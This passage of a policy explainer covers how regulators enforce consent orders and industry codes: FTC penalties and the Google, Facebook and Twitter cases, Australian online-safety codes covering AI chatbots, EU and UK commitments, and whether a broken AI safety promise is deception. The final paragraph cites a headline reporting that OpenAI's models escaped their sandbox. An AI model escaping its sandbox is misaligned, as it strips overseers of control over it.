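An audit measures a company against criteria fixed in advance, but an assessment can certify that the company meets a standard it set itself, according to *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* (2018) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar certificate to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. At Northfield, an assessor using the company's own standard would confirm that it had a testing policy and a testing manager, while an auditor would take a heater off the production line and test it.

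Assessors who are too strict may also lose the client. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote in a dissenting statement that outside monitors often lack independence from the companies that pay them (Chopra, 2019). Auditors under the Accord could face the same pressure.

A monitor who answers to the regulator is more independent. The FTC often appoints one when it lets a merger go ahead on conditions, for example to make sure the companies sell a competitor a factory in working order. The companies pay the monitor, but the monitor acts for the FTC and reports to it. Gray similarly recommended that privacy assessors report directly to the FTC. A 2014 settlement with the car lender Consumer Portfolio Services had already given FTC staff access to an outside monitor's employees and working papers.

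Even this kind of monitor can miss conduct that falls outside the order, and needs cooperation from a company that may resent the cost. In 2013 a federal judge appointed a monitor for Apple after finding that it had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices. Apple objected to the monitor's bill of $138,432 for the first two weeks and to his requests to interview its executives. An appeals court briefly suspended his work while it considered Apple's complaints, then rejected them.

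### Reports from children's privacy programmes

In children's online privacy, industry programmes check their own members and report the results to the FTC. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 lets an industry group ask the FTC to approve its privacy guidelines. A company that joins an approved programme and follows its guidelines counts as complying with the FTC's rule on children's data. The programme must review every member at least once a year, discipline those that break the guidelines and send the FTC an annual report.

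Until 2025 a programme could report the results of its reviews as an aggregate. The FTC could learn that most members had passed without learning how any particular company had done. It amended the rule that year, and the annual report must now include:

- the name of every member, with each website or app that the programme has approved
- the name of any company that has left the programme
- copies of consumer complaints about members' violations of the guidelines
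- each disciplinary action, and how the programme decides when to discipline a member
- an account of the programme's business model, including whether it sells members other services, such as training.

Programmes must also publish a list of their members and approved services and update it every six months. Every three years, they must describe the technology they use to assess members.

These changes address a conflict of interest. A programme depends on its members' fees, and a company that finds one programme too strict can move to another. Chopra had compared the programmes' position to that of the paid assessors. In 2021 a programme run by Aristotle International gave up its approval after FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members properly.

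Poor checking can go unnoticed for years, as an earlier case had shown. TRUSTe sold privacy seals for companies to display on their websites and told the public that it reviewed every holder each year. In 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this review more than 1,000 times since 2006. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

The new rule lets the FTC see when a company leaves a programme shortly after a run of complaints. But the programmes still review companies that pay them, and they have no disciplinary action to report if they find no violations.

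### Counting the violations

If a check reveals a breach, the FTC can't impose a civil penalty itself. It refers the case to the Department of Justice, which can sue in federal court. The FTC can sue only if the department declines or doesn't file within 45 days. Gray explains that the government has to show that a violation is more likely than not, but doesn't have to show that any consumer lost money. Proving contempt of a court's decree requires stronger, "clear and convincing" evidence.

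Section 5(l) of the FTC Act sets the penalty for violating an FTC order. The maximum normally rises with inflation every January, but it stayed at $53,088 in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the October 2025 inflation figure that the law requires for the calculation. Vought (2026) therefore told federal agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. According to the eCFR, this maximum applies to any penalty a court assesses after 17 January 2025, even for an earlier breach.

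Each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A congressional committee, quoted in *United States v. Papercraft Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 1975), reasoned that a company could otherwise ignore an order to undo an illegal merger and simply pay a $5,000 fine. In *United States v. ITT Continental Baking Co* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court applied daily penalties to a baking company that had bought other bakeries in breach of a consent order, because the violation continued for as long as the company kept them.

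When a breach ends as soon as it happens, violations are counted by act rather than by day. In *FTC v. Consolidated Foods Corporation*, the court explained that an illegal discount ends with the sale, so each sale counts as one violation. The same applies to advertising. In *United States v. JB Williams Company, Inc* (1973), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, the government sought $500,000 from the maker of the tonic Geritol and its advertising agency, or $5,000 for each of 100 showings of eleven television advertisements. Counting each advertisement once would have given a maximum of $55,000.

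A mass mailing can produce millions of violations if each letter counts as one. Reader's Digest mailed promotional "travel checks" and bonds that a court found as deceptive as the imitation cheque that had led to its consent order. The trial court treated every letter as a violation, for a total of 17,940,521 violations, according to the Third Circuit's *United States v. Reader's Digest Association Inc*.

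Suppose an order requires Northfield to test each model before selling it and forbids false claims about testing. Northfield sells eight untested models for 200 days, and puts a false "safety tested" label on 40,000 heaters. The maximum penalty depends on what the court counts:

| One violation is | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole failure to test | 1 | $53,088 |
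| Each untested model | 8 | $424,704 |
| Each day of selling untested heaters | 200 | $10.6 million |
| Each model on each day | 1,600 | $84.9 million |
| Each heater with a false label | 40,000 | $2.12 billion |

The first count is unlikely, because Northfield's failure continued from day to day. The last count has some support from the Reader's Digest case, since each label could mislead a different buyer. FTC lawyers also influence what a breach could cost through the wording of the order. A duty to test "each model" helps the government to argue for counting by model, while a duty to "maintain a testing programme" suggests a single failure that continues each day.

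### From the maximum to the actual sum

Judges seldom award anything close to the maximum. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Approving Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment* (2012) lists five factors for setting a penalty:

- whether the company acted in good or bad faith
- how much it injured the public
- how much it can pay
- the need to remove what it gained from the breach
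- the need to uphold the FTC's authority.

Reader's Digest paid $1.75 million, just under ten cents for each letter. Daniel Chapter One, which claimed that its dietary supplements could treat cancer, defied an FTC order for 784 days. The maximum penalty was $16,000 a day, or $12.5 million in total, according to LexBlog, but the court awarded about $3.5 million, or $4,500 a day.

The gap was even wider for Dish Network, a satellite television company that broke the FTC's telemarketing rule. The theoretical maximum penalty was more than $727 billion. The court found "years and years of careless and reckless conduct" and awarded $168 million, which was 12 per cent of Dish's profits. *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019) describes this as the largest civil penalty a court had awarded in a litigated FTC consumer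 protection case.

When a breach involves millions of letters or phone calls, the limit on the penalty for each violation has little effect, and the total depends largely on how the judge weighs the five factors. The limit matters much more when a court counts only a few violations, as it might under California's frontier AI law, which caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

Individuals may also have to pay penalties. Chopra argued that an FTC order binds a company's officers and directors even if it does not name them, and that they must take all reasonable steps to make the company comply. He cited two settlements from the 1990s in which officers paid penalties for violating orders.

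### When does a penalty deter?

A company that cares only about money will obey an order if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that it will have to pay, F is what it would pay, and G is what it would gain from the breach.

Suppose Northfield would save $300,000 by skipping its tests and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of paying a penalty. The penalty would have to exceed $3 million to deter it. If a court counted 200 days of violation, the maximum penalty of $10.6 million would be more than enough. But Daniel Chapter One paid only 28 per cent of its maximum, and the same share here would be $2.99 million, slightly too little.

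A company that breaks an order is less likely to pay a penalty than to be discovered, because the FTC must also decide to pursue the case and then win or settle it. If discovery, pursuit and success each have a 50 per cent chance once the previous step has happened, the chance of paying, p, is one in eight, and the penalty would have to be more than eight times the gain to deter the breach. A penalty equal to the gain deters only a company that is certain to pay it, so a judge who wants to deter breaches has to set the penalty higher than the gain.

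Better monitoring can substitute for a larger penalty, since doubling p has the same effect as doubling F. That may be easier where judges are reluctant to award large sums or the company could not pay them. The formula leaves out other important consequences of a breach, such as bad publicity and the years of extra duties that usually follow. It also assumes that somebody at the company makes the comparison. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales may not care about a penalty the company might pay in five years.

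### Google's $22.5 million penalty

In 2010 Google launched a social network called Buzz through Gmail. The FTC alleged that Google had told Gmail users it would use their information only to provide email, and had misled them about what Buzz would make public. Google settled, and the resulting order, from October 2011, barred it from misrepresenting how much control people had over their information. The order also barred Google from falsely claiming to follow any privacy or security programme, including one sponsored by an industry body.

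The breach involved cookies, small files that advertisers can use to track people across websites. Apple's Safari browser blocked most third-party cookies by default, and Google told Safari users that this setting "effectively accomplishes the same thing" as opting out of its advertising cookie. But Safari made an exception when a user submitted a form. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Google used hidden code to signal to Safari that the user was submitting a form. Safari then accepted a first cookie from Google's advertising domain, and after that all others from the same domain.

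The government also accused Google of falsely claiming to follow an industry code. Google had told the public that it belonged to the Network Advertising Initiative, a self-regulatory body for online advertising. The body's code required members to disclose what data they collected and how they used it, but Google had not disclosed the Safari tracking. Because the 2011 order already covered such claims, the government could immediately seek penalties, which at the time were up to $16,000 per violation.

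Google agreed in August 2012 to pay $22.5 million, which the FTC called its largest penalty for violating an order. Google had taken in $36.5 billion from advertising the year before, or $100 million a day, so the penalty equalled about five and a half hours of that revenue. The new duties were also modest, requiring Google to maintain systems to delete the cookies until February 2014 and then report on its compliance.

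Google denied liability in the settlement, and Commissioner Thomas Rosch voted against it for that reason. The other four commissioners replied in the FTC's *Statement of the Commission* (2012) that the most important question was whether Google would obey the order in future. They conceded that "almost any penalty can be dismissed as insufficient" for a company of Google's size.

Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, asked the court to reject Google's $22.5 million settlement. It calculated that the maximum penalty would exceed $3 billion even if only one in a thousand Safari users had seen the false statement. The judge approved the settlement because the government had not alleged large losses for consumers or large profits for Google.

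The penalty looks larger relative to Google's gain from the breach, which Chopra later said it exceeded more than five times over. By the formula above, a penalty of five times the gain deters a company that expects a better than 20 per cent chance of paying. Google's managers may have thought their chance of paying was lower than that, because ordinary users could not see the tracking. Jonathan Mayer, a researcher at Stanford University, discovered it.

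### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

In 2011, the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving its users in several ways, including by making their lists of friends public after they had chosen to keep them private. The 2012 order prohibited Facebook from making misrepresentations about privacy. It also required the company to run a privacy programme, with an outside assessment every two years.

Facebook let apps collect information about their users' friends. A notice on its main privacy settings page warned users about this, but four months after the order became final, Facebook removed it and let the collection continue, according to the FTC. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop the practice, but it privately gave existing apps another year, and the FTC alleged that the sharing continued until at least June 2018. According to Chopra, internal documents showed that Facebook let apps collect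 excessive data if they spent enough on advertising, and cut off apps that spent less. One of the developers with continued access harvested data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that profiled American voters.

PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing Facebook's privacy programme while this was happening. Renda reported for Courthouse News that the assessors found the company's efforts to protect user data adequate for the two years to February 2017. However, IAPP cites a New York Times report that an assessment had uncovered Facebook's failure to police how its partners handled data, but that nothing came of it.

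The $5 billion that Facebook agreed to pay in July 2019 was about 9 per cent of its revenue for 2018 and 23 per cent of its profit, according to Simons and colleagues. A new 20-year order also gave it duties that went much further than Google's:

- An independent committee of the board oversees privacy. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls most of the votes but too few to remove its members for doing their job.
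- Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers each certify every quarter that the privacy programme meets the order's requirements. A false certification can lead to civil or criminal penalties for them personally.
- Facebook reviews the privacy risks of each new or changed product before launching it, and keeps a written record.
- It reports any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users within 30 days of discovering it.
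- The assessor has to gather and test evidence independently, without relying mainly on what managers say. The FTC can remove an assessor who does the job badly.

The commissioners approved the settlement 3–2. Simons and colleagues, who formed the majority, argued that no court would have given them as much. As a share of profits, the penalty was almost twice the largest that any court had awarded in an FTC case, and a judge would have been unlikely to reorganise Facebook's board. Chopra replied that the order let Facebook decide how much data to collect, as long as it documented the decision. He compared this to ordering carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of installing them. He also objected that the settlement protected the company and its executives from claims over breaches that the FTC had not identified.

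The Dish case suggests that the majority was right about the money. Chopra's objection to the new duties is harder to answer, because Facebook could comply with many of them and still launch a product that put users' privacy at risk. Simons and colleagues thought that only Congress could impose general limits on data collection. The judge who approved the settlement in April 2020 took a similar view. MediaPost's *Facebook's $5 Billion Settlement With FTC Over 'Stunning' Privacy Violations Granted Approval* reports that he called the alleged violations "stunning" but deferred to the FTC.

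In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of violating the new order as well. Meta disputed this. The FTC relied partly on the new assessor, who had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, though one case can't prove that the stricter rules for assessors led to those findings.

### Twitter's $150 million penalty

Twitter's first order followed two break-ins in 2009, when hackers gained administrative control of the service and sent messages from other people's accounts, including Barack Obama's. The FTC accused Twitter of exaggerating its security. The 2011 order barred Twitter from misleading users about how it protected their private information, and required it to have a security programme with an outside assessment every two years for ten years.

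The order prohibited misleading statements about private information. Twitter breached it by asking users for a phone number or email address for security without making clear that it also used these details for advertising. More than 140 million people supplied them from 2013 to 2019, and Twitter let advertisers use them to find people whose details the advertisers already had.

As with Google, the government added an allegation about a voluntary programme. Twitter had said that it complied with the EU-US Privacy Shield, under which American companies could promise to protect Europeans' data. The programme restricted the use of data for purposes other than those it was collected for. Joining was optional, but a company that claimed to comply was required to comply.

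In May 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, about 3 per cent of its 2021 revenue of $5.1 billion, or eleven days' revenue. Facebook had paid about 33 days' revenue. Twitter made a loss in 2021, so the penalty may have been harder to absorb than a similar share of revenue would be for a profitable company.

The new order barred Twitter from profiting from the data it had collected deceptively. Twitter had to tell users what it had done and offer them a way to secure their accounts without giving a phone number. It also had to limit employees' access to personal data, review new products for privacy risks, report data breaches to the FTC and pay for new outside assessments.

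The earlier assessments had not exposed the practice. They covered Twitter's security programme, so an assessor could have checked whether the phone numbers were safe from hackers without asking how the advertising department used them. The public learned of the practice when Twitter admitted it.

### Do orders change what companies do?

All three companies were under orders when they broke their promises again, and in each case someone other than the assessor made the breach public. In 2018, IAPP asked whether FTC orders had become "something of a privacy paper tiger" that companies satisfied by checking boxes. Gray worried that the orders could even do harm if people shared more information because they believed the FTC was protecting it.

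It is hard to judge how well the assessments work because the public has seen only heavily redacted versions, and Gray found the language "almost impenetrable". Her evidence shows that the assessors asked easy questions, but it doesn't show how the companies treated users' data from day to day, since a company with a weak assessment may still have a careful privacy team.

The wording of the orders could also make them hard to enforce. Google and Facebook had to maintain a programme "reasonably designed" to "address" privacy risks, and Gray doubted that the FTC could easily prove that a programme fell short. Facebook also gave device makers such as Apple and Samsung access to information about users' friends and, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, argued that its order allowed this under an exception for "service providers". A company may therefore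 find a way to repeat its misconduct that its order does not cover.

These three famous violations don't show how often companies break their orders. Defenders of the system can argue that three would be a small share of the total, since the FTC had brought hundreds of privacy cases by the end of 2018 and companies that obey their orders don't make the news. But not all of those cases produced comparable orders, and some violations may have gone unnoticed. Violations by small companies are more likely to stay hidden, because those companies attract fewer researchers and journalists than Google or Facebook.

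A fair test would compare companies under orders with similar companies that have none, as King and Lenox did for members and non-members of the chemical industry's code. It would also need a measure of conduct that does not come from the companies. Emissions data provided that for chemical plants, but no public inventory shows how companies use personal data.

Twitter offers some direct evidence that an order can affect decisions inside a company. After Elon Musk bought it in 2022, he told staff to give a group of outside journalists full access to its internal systems. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, told Congress in a 2024 letter that this could have violated the company's FTC order. Longtime security employees intervened, and the journalists had to ask staff to look things up for them. The order gave those employees a legal reason to refuse Musk, though they might have objected without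 it, and Khan had an interest in showing that it worked.

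## How do other countries make industry codes binding?

Australia can turn a code that an industry wrote into binding rules for every company in that industry, including those that never agreed to it. The European Union and the United Kingdom mostly bind one company at a time, by accepting promises that the company makes in order to end an investigation, much as the FTC does with consent orders.

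### Australia's registered codes

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 divides the online industry into eight sections, including social media, search engines and app stores. Parliament intended the trade associations for each section to write a code on illegal and age-restricted material. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), decides whether to register each code.

Under the text in the Federal Register of Legislation (2021), eSafety can ask an association to write a code on particular subjects and must give it at least 120 days to do so. The association must publish a draft and give the public and the industry at least 30 days to comment. eSafety can then register the code if it provides "appropriate community safeguards".

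A registered code applies to every company in that section of the industry, whether or not it belongs to the association. If Australia regulated heaters this way, Northfield would have to test them even if it resigned from its association.

eSafety can refuse an inadequate draft and write an "industry standard" instead. It can also write a standard if the association ignores the request or misses its interim targets. It can replace a registered code only after the code has been registered for at least 180 days and the association has had a chance to fix it.

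A company that breaks a registered code faces a civil penalty only if eSafety directs it to comply and it disobeys, but a company that breaks a standard can face one straight away. An association that submits a weak draft code therefore risks getting a standard it did not write, with less warning before its members have to pay.

The maximum penalty was once only 500 "penalty units", the units in which Australian statutes express fines. The Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024* (2024) raised it to 30,000. A unit has been worth A$364 since July 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026), and a company can owe five times as much as an individual, so the maximum is now A$54.6 million. The 2024 Act also set aside the usual rule that each day of a continuing breach counts separately. The maximum is therefore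 less open to argument than under an FTC order, but it doesn't grow if a company delays.

### How the codes came to cover AI chatbots

The industry associations wrote eight draft codes on the most harmful material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorism. In June 2023 eSafety accepted five of them, according to the Australian Government. It refused two drafts, covering services such as file storage, dating sites and instant messaging, because the drafts lacked appropriate safeguards (Medianet release, 2023). It later registered a code for search engines and wrote its own standards for the two sections whose drafts it had refused. The standards took effect on 22 December 2024 (eSafety, *Compliance and Enforcement Policy*, 2024), about 18 months after the refusal.

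The next set of codes was meant to protect children from pornography, violence and material about self-harm. According to its *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes*, eSafety asked five associations for drafts in July 2024. The drafts were due that December, but eSafety granted several extensions. In April 2025 it told the associations that none of the drafts was good enough and gave them until 20 May to make improvements.

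eSafety registered three of the revised codes in June and asked for changes to the others. One of its main concerns was AI companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or romantic partner. The drafts had measures for these chatbots but did not extend them to chatbots inside social media and messaging services. The associations returned new drafts in July, and eSafety registered six more codes in September. The last of them took effect on 9 March 2026, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards*, 20 months after the original request.

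Companion chatbots must now check their users' ages unless they are unable to generate sexually explicit material. They must also offer crisis and mental health information, according to Medianet (2026). eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* lists other generative AI services among those the codes cover.

eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* records two cases, in May and June 2026, in which it considered that a service had failed to check ages before letting people generate restricted material with AI. eSafety withheld both names on public safety grounds. That may be sensible if publicity would send children to the service, but it removes the embarrassment that is often a large part of the punishment.

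eSafety can also settle. In August 2026 the gaming company Roblox gave it an undertaking, a formal promise to a regulator, to take steps such as making the accounts of children under 16 private by default. The messaging service Telegram was in court at the time over alleged breaches of the same standard, including a failure to remove terrorist material.

### Codes that companies can opt into

In Australia, the government can "prescribe" an industry code by regulation and make it either mandatory or voluntary. A company that opts into a prescribed voluntary code is then legally required to follow it. The Australian Treasury's *What are industry codes of conduct?* explains that breaking an applicable prescribed code contravenes section 51AD of the Competition and Consumer Act. The competition regulator, the ACCC, enforces prescribed codes but not codes that an industry runs by itself.

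The best-known example covered supermarkets' treatment of their suppliers. The two largest chains, Coles and Woolworths, drafted the code with the food manufacturers' trade association, and the government prescribed it in 2015. It bound only retailers and wholesalers that had chosen to join, as FoodLegal's *Food and Grocery Code of Conduct* notes. Members could also withdraw. The ACCC could take a member to court for breaking the code, but the code provided no civil penalties. After a 2024 review criticised these weaknesses, the government made the code mandatory for the largest supermarkets from April 2025 and added penalties.

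Suppliers had more protection when companies opted in than they would have had from a promise on a website. But a government that wants companies to volunteer has a reason to keep the duties and penalties light, because companies can otherwise stay out.

### EU commitments and the Microsoft fine

The European Commission enforces EU competition law under Regulation 1/2003. When the Commission intends to order a company to end an infringement, the company can offer commitments that meet its concerns. Article 9 allows the Commission to make those commitments binding and close the case without deciding whether the company broke the law (EUR-Lex, 2009).

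The OECD explains that the alternative, a decision under Article 7, requires the Commission to find an infringement and lets it impose a fine. A company that offers commitments avoids both. The Commission saves time and may get voluntary concessions that go further than an order could, which the EU's highest court accepted in *Commission v Alrosa* (2010).

If the company breaks its commitments, the Commission has to prove only that breach. It can fine the company up to 10 per cent of its total turnover, according to Mondaq, and can reopen the original case. To force the company to comply, it can also charge up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay, according to Better Regulation's *Article 24 Periodic penalty payments*.

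In Microsoft's case, for example, the European Commission suspected that the company was competing unfairly by tying its browser, Internet Explorer, to Windows. In 2009 Microsoft committed to show European users a screen where they could choose a different browser. It then left the screen out of a Windows 7 update, and about 15 million users did not see it between May 2011 and July 2012. The Commission fined Microsoft in March 2013, as *The Increasing (Ab)use of Commitments in European Antitrust Law* (Grassani, 2013) reported. The fine was €561 million, about 1 per cent of the company's annual turnover.

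The Commission never had to prove that tying the browser to Windows was illegal. But it took more than a year to notice that the screen was missing, although anyone with an affected computer could have seen this. Joaquín Almunia, the competition commissioner, said he had trusted Microsoft's own compliance reports. The EU had strong powers to punish a breach, but like the FTC, it relied on companies to report on their own compliance.

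### TikTok and the disinformation code

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 applies the same design to online platforms. Under Article 71, the Commission can accept binding commitments from a very large platform it is investigating. The Commission can fine a platform that breaks them up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

TikTok was the first company to settle this way. In April 2024 it launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a programme that rewarded users for tasks such as watching videos and inviting friends. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not done so, and was particularly worried that the programme could be addictive for children. It opened a case and threatened to suspend the programme, and TikTok then suspended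 it voluntarily. TikTok committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. The Commission made these commitments binding in August.

The case took 105 days, far less than most contested cases. TikTok gave up a feature it had only just introduced, so it probably lost little by agreeing to the commitment. The settlement also did not establish what an adequate risk assessment would have looked like, which other platforms might have wanted to know.

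The Act also gives some legal weight to codes that cover many companies. Platforms and advertisers agreed a voluntary code on disinformation in 2018 and strengthened it in 2022. In February 2025 the Commission endorsed it as a code of conduct under the Act, with effect from 1 July.

Signing remains voluntary, and the Commission cannot fine a company simply for breaking the code. But very large platforms have a separate legal duty to reduce serious risks to society, and following the code can help show they are doing so. Their annual independent audits must cover any such code they have signed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly gives developers a way to show they are obeying a statute.

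A signatory can still leave the code, as Twitter did in May 2023, or stay and drop the commitments it dislikes. Google said in January 2025, shortly before the conversion, that it would withdraw from the commitments on fact-checking. Attaching legal consequences to a voluntary code may therefore make it easier to enforce but less ambitious.

### UK undertakings

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law. It can accept binding commitments from a company it suspects of restricting competition, and undertakings from one it suspects of misleading consumers.

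In 2022 the CMA began investigating three fashion retailers, ASOS, Boohoo and George at Asda, over vague claims that their clothes were good for the environment. All three signed undertakings in March 2024 without admitting that they had broken the law, and the CMA did not find that they had. They agreed to make their claims specific, for example by stating the percentage of recycled fibre in a garment, and to set clear criteria for including clothes in an environmental range. They must also report to the CMA on their compliance.

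At the time, the CMA could not fine a company for breaking consumer law or an undertaking. It had to ask a court for an order, and the company risked punishment only if it then disobeyed that order.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 removed most of these steps. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a company broke consumer law and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. If a company breaks, without a reasonable excuse, an undertaking given under the new system, the CMA can fine it up to 5 per cent of turnover and add a daily penalty until it complies. The company can appeal to a court. The FTC, by contrast, needs a court to impose any penalty.

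### Consent, exit, proof and sanction

| Design | Who is bound | How a company gets out | What the regulator must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian registered code | Every company in that section of the industry | It stops providing the service | A breach of the code, then of a direction to comply | A$54.6 million |
| Australian prescribed voluntary code | Companies that opt in | It withdraws | A breach of the code | Set for each code; none in the 2015 grocery code |
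| EU commitments | The company that offered them | They expire, or the Commission reopens the case | A breach of the commitments | 10 per cent of turnover, or 6 per cent under the Digital Services Act |
| EU code of conduct for platforms | Companies that sign | It withdraws | A breach of the Act, not just of the code | None for breaking the code alone |
| UK consumer undertaking | The company that gave it | The CMA releases it | A breach of the undertaking | 5 per cent of turnover, plus a daily penalty |

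Codes that companies can easily leave tend to have weak sanctions. Companies can leave the EU disinformation code, as they could the Australian grocery code, and neither code had a penalty of its own. Regulators have more power when a company cannot leave without permission, but to bind companies this way they need either a statute that covers the whole industry or a suspected violation that makes the company willing to sign an agreement.

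The penalties also differ in the size of company they suit. A penalty of A$54.6 million could ruin a small chatbot developer, but a company with US$300 billion in annual revenue takes in more than that every two hours. A cap based on turnover grows with the company, and at 5 per cent it would be US$15 billion for the larger one. Microsoft's fine suggests that regulators may stay well below the cap, as American judges do.

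### Does industry write weak rules for itself?

An industry that drafts its own code has a reason to make it easy to meet. It knows more than the regulator about what its products can do and what a safeguard would cost, so it can present a cheap measure as the best available. Commitments have the same problem, because the company under investigation writes the first offer.

Supporters of the Australian design reply that the regulator can refuse a weak draft and impose its own rules. eSafety's record supports them. It refused two drafts in 2023 and wrote standards to replace them, so the associations had good reason to take its complaints seriously in 2025. They revised their drafts until eSafety registered a code for every section of the industry. They might have conceded less to a regulator that had never written a standard. The European Commission and the CMA can similarly threaten to reject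 an offer and continue investigating, but they would then have to prove the original violation.

eSafety's power to refuse a code has limits. It judges whether a code's safeguards are appropriate, and appropriate safeguards may fall well short of the best that companies could provide. Refusal also takes time, and 18 months without a binding code or standard is a serious drawback in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

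On 25 November 2026 Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care, which will replace the country's online safety codes and standards in a year (Daily Maverick, *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content*, 2026). Platforms will have to assess and reduce the risks of their services themselves, instead of following a code for their section of the industry. The law also covers AI chatbots (Goel, *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*, 2026) and lets Australians sue a platform for breaching its duty. The maximum fine will be 5 per cent of global turnover or about A$109 million, whichever is greater.

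The industry group DIGI, which had helped draft the codes, called the new law "too vague" and said that businesses did not know how to comply. DIGI has an interest in lighter regulation, but codes do give companies clearer requirements. It is easier for a company to check whether its chatbot verifies users' ages than whether it has done enough to keep them safe. A general duty is harder for an industry to weaken in advance, but eSafety and the courts will have to work out what it requires.

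## Can a broken AI safety promise be punished as deception?

A broken AI safety promise can probably be punished as deception under American consumer law if the promise was specific and mattered to customers. No American court appears to have ruled on such a case yet, but California sued OpenAI partly on this basis in November 2026, and the FTC is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic.

In July 2023, when advocacy groups and some members of Congress were calling for enforceable AI rules, the law firm Kelley Drye argued that Section 5 covers promises to consumers wherever a company makes them, including in a blog post or at a public event. Senior executives had publicly affirmed the new AI commitments at the White House, and companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had then written about them on their websites. The firm added that state consumer laws give attorneys general almost the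 same power. The government had already made a similar accusation against Google over an advertising industry code.

### Testing two promises

Suppose an AI developer called Dunmore makes two promises on the page where it sells subscriptions. One is "We will publish a test report before release." The other is "We aim to develop AI safely." Dunmore then cuts its testing from six weeks to one and releases a new model without a report.

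The FTC's test for deception starts with a representation, omission or practice. Both of Dunmore's promises are representations, but only the first can clearly turn out false, because anyone can check whether a report appeared before the model did. To disprove the second, the FTC would have to show that Dunmore did not aim at safety, and poor safety work alone would not prove that.

Courts have been reluctant to treat aims as facts. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive left in 2010 after breaking the company's ethics code, and shareholders sued because the company had promoted that code. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017, partly because it thought the code expressed aspirations, which could not be objectively false. Shareholder suits follow stricter rules than FTC cases, but a court could easily reason the same way about Dunmore's aim.

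The FTC must next show that the promise would mislead a reasonable consumer. It doesn't have to prove that Dunmore meant to deceive anyone, or find a customer who believed the promise. Dunmore's best defence is that when it made the promise it intended to publish a report, and that it changed its plans later. That doesn't help with people who subscribed after the release, because by then Dunmore knew it had published no report and was still telling customers that it published one before each release.

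Vague wording may also protect companies less than they expect. Kelley Drye pointed out that the FTC considers the "net impression" of a company's statements, including what they imply to an ordinary consumer. If Dunmore prints "We aim to develop AI safely" under the heading "Tested by experts, every time", a customer could reasonably conclude that experts test every model. The FTC could then accuse Dunmore of making a false claim about testing. Without the heading, the sentence is probably too vague to mislead customers.

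Finally, the promise has to be material to a customer's choice. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material. Dunmore could try to rebut that presumption. Someone who uses its chatbot to write emails may not care whether the company tested whether it would help someone make biological weapons, but a bank choosing a model for its own systems might read the test report closely.

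Opinion polls are weaker evidence of materiality. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a survey in which eight in ten American adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can hold that view and still choose the cheapest chatbot. Dunmore's sales data would be more useful, especially if its marketing staff had found that the promise brought in customers.

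Even the promise of a report is imprecise. Dunmore could satisfy it with a single page or dispute what counts as a release. In March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a version it described as experimental, weeks before it published a safety report. A developer in that position can argue that the real release came later.

### Promises to governments, revised promises and people who aren't customers

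Consumers never see some AI promises. The Seoul signatories made their commitments to governments, and a customer who has never heard of those commitments can't have relied on them. The FTC would need to show that a signatory repeated the promise to customers, as several companies did with the White House commitments.

In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that the state's consumer laws could apply to what Nike had told newspapers and university officials about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Nike argued that its statements were part of a public debate and protected by the constitutional right to free speech. The court disagreed because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to an audience that included potential customers. Nike later settled, so no court decided whether the claims were false. An AI developer's description of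 its own safety tests is similar to Nike's claims, but its opinions about AI policy would be much harder to challenge.

Developers can also revise their promises. If Dunmore deletes its promise in May and releases the model in June, people who subscribe in June have no grounds for complaint, but someone who bought an annual subscription in April might. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, of weakening its privacy policy and applying the new version to data it had already collected. Those customers could not take their data back, whereas Dunmore could offer its April subscriber a refund, and a court might think that was enough.

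According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain red lines. A company that announces such a change has probably deceived nobody. The Institute's more serious criticism was that the companies still publicly suggested they were willing to pause. That could be deceptive, but a company's stated willingness to pause is as hard to disprove as a stated aim.

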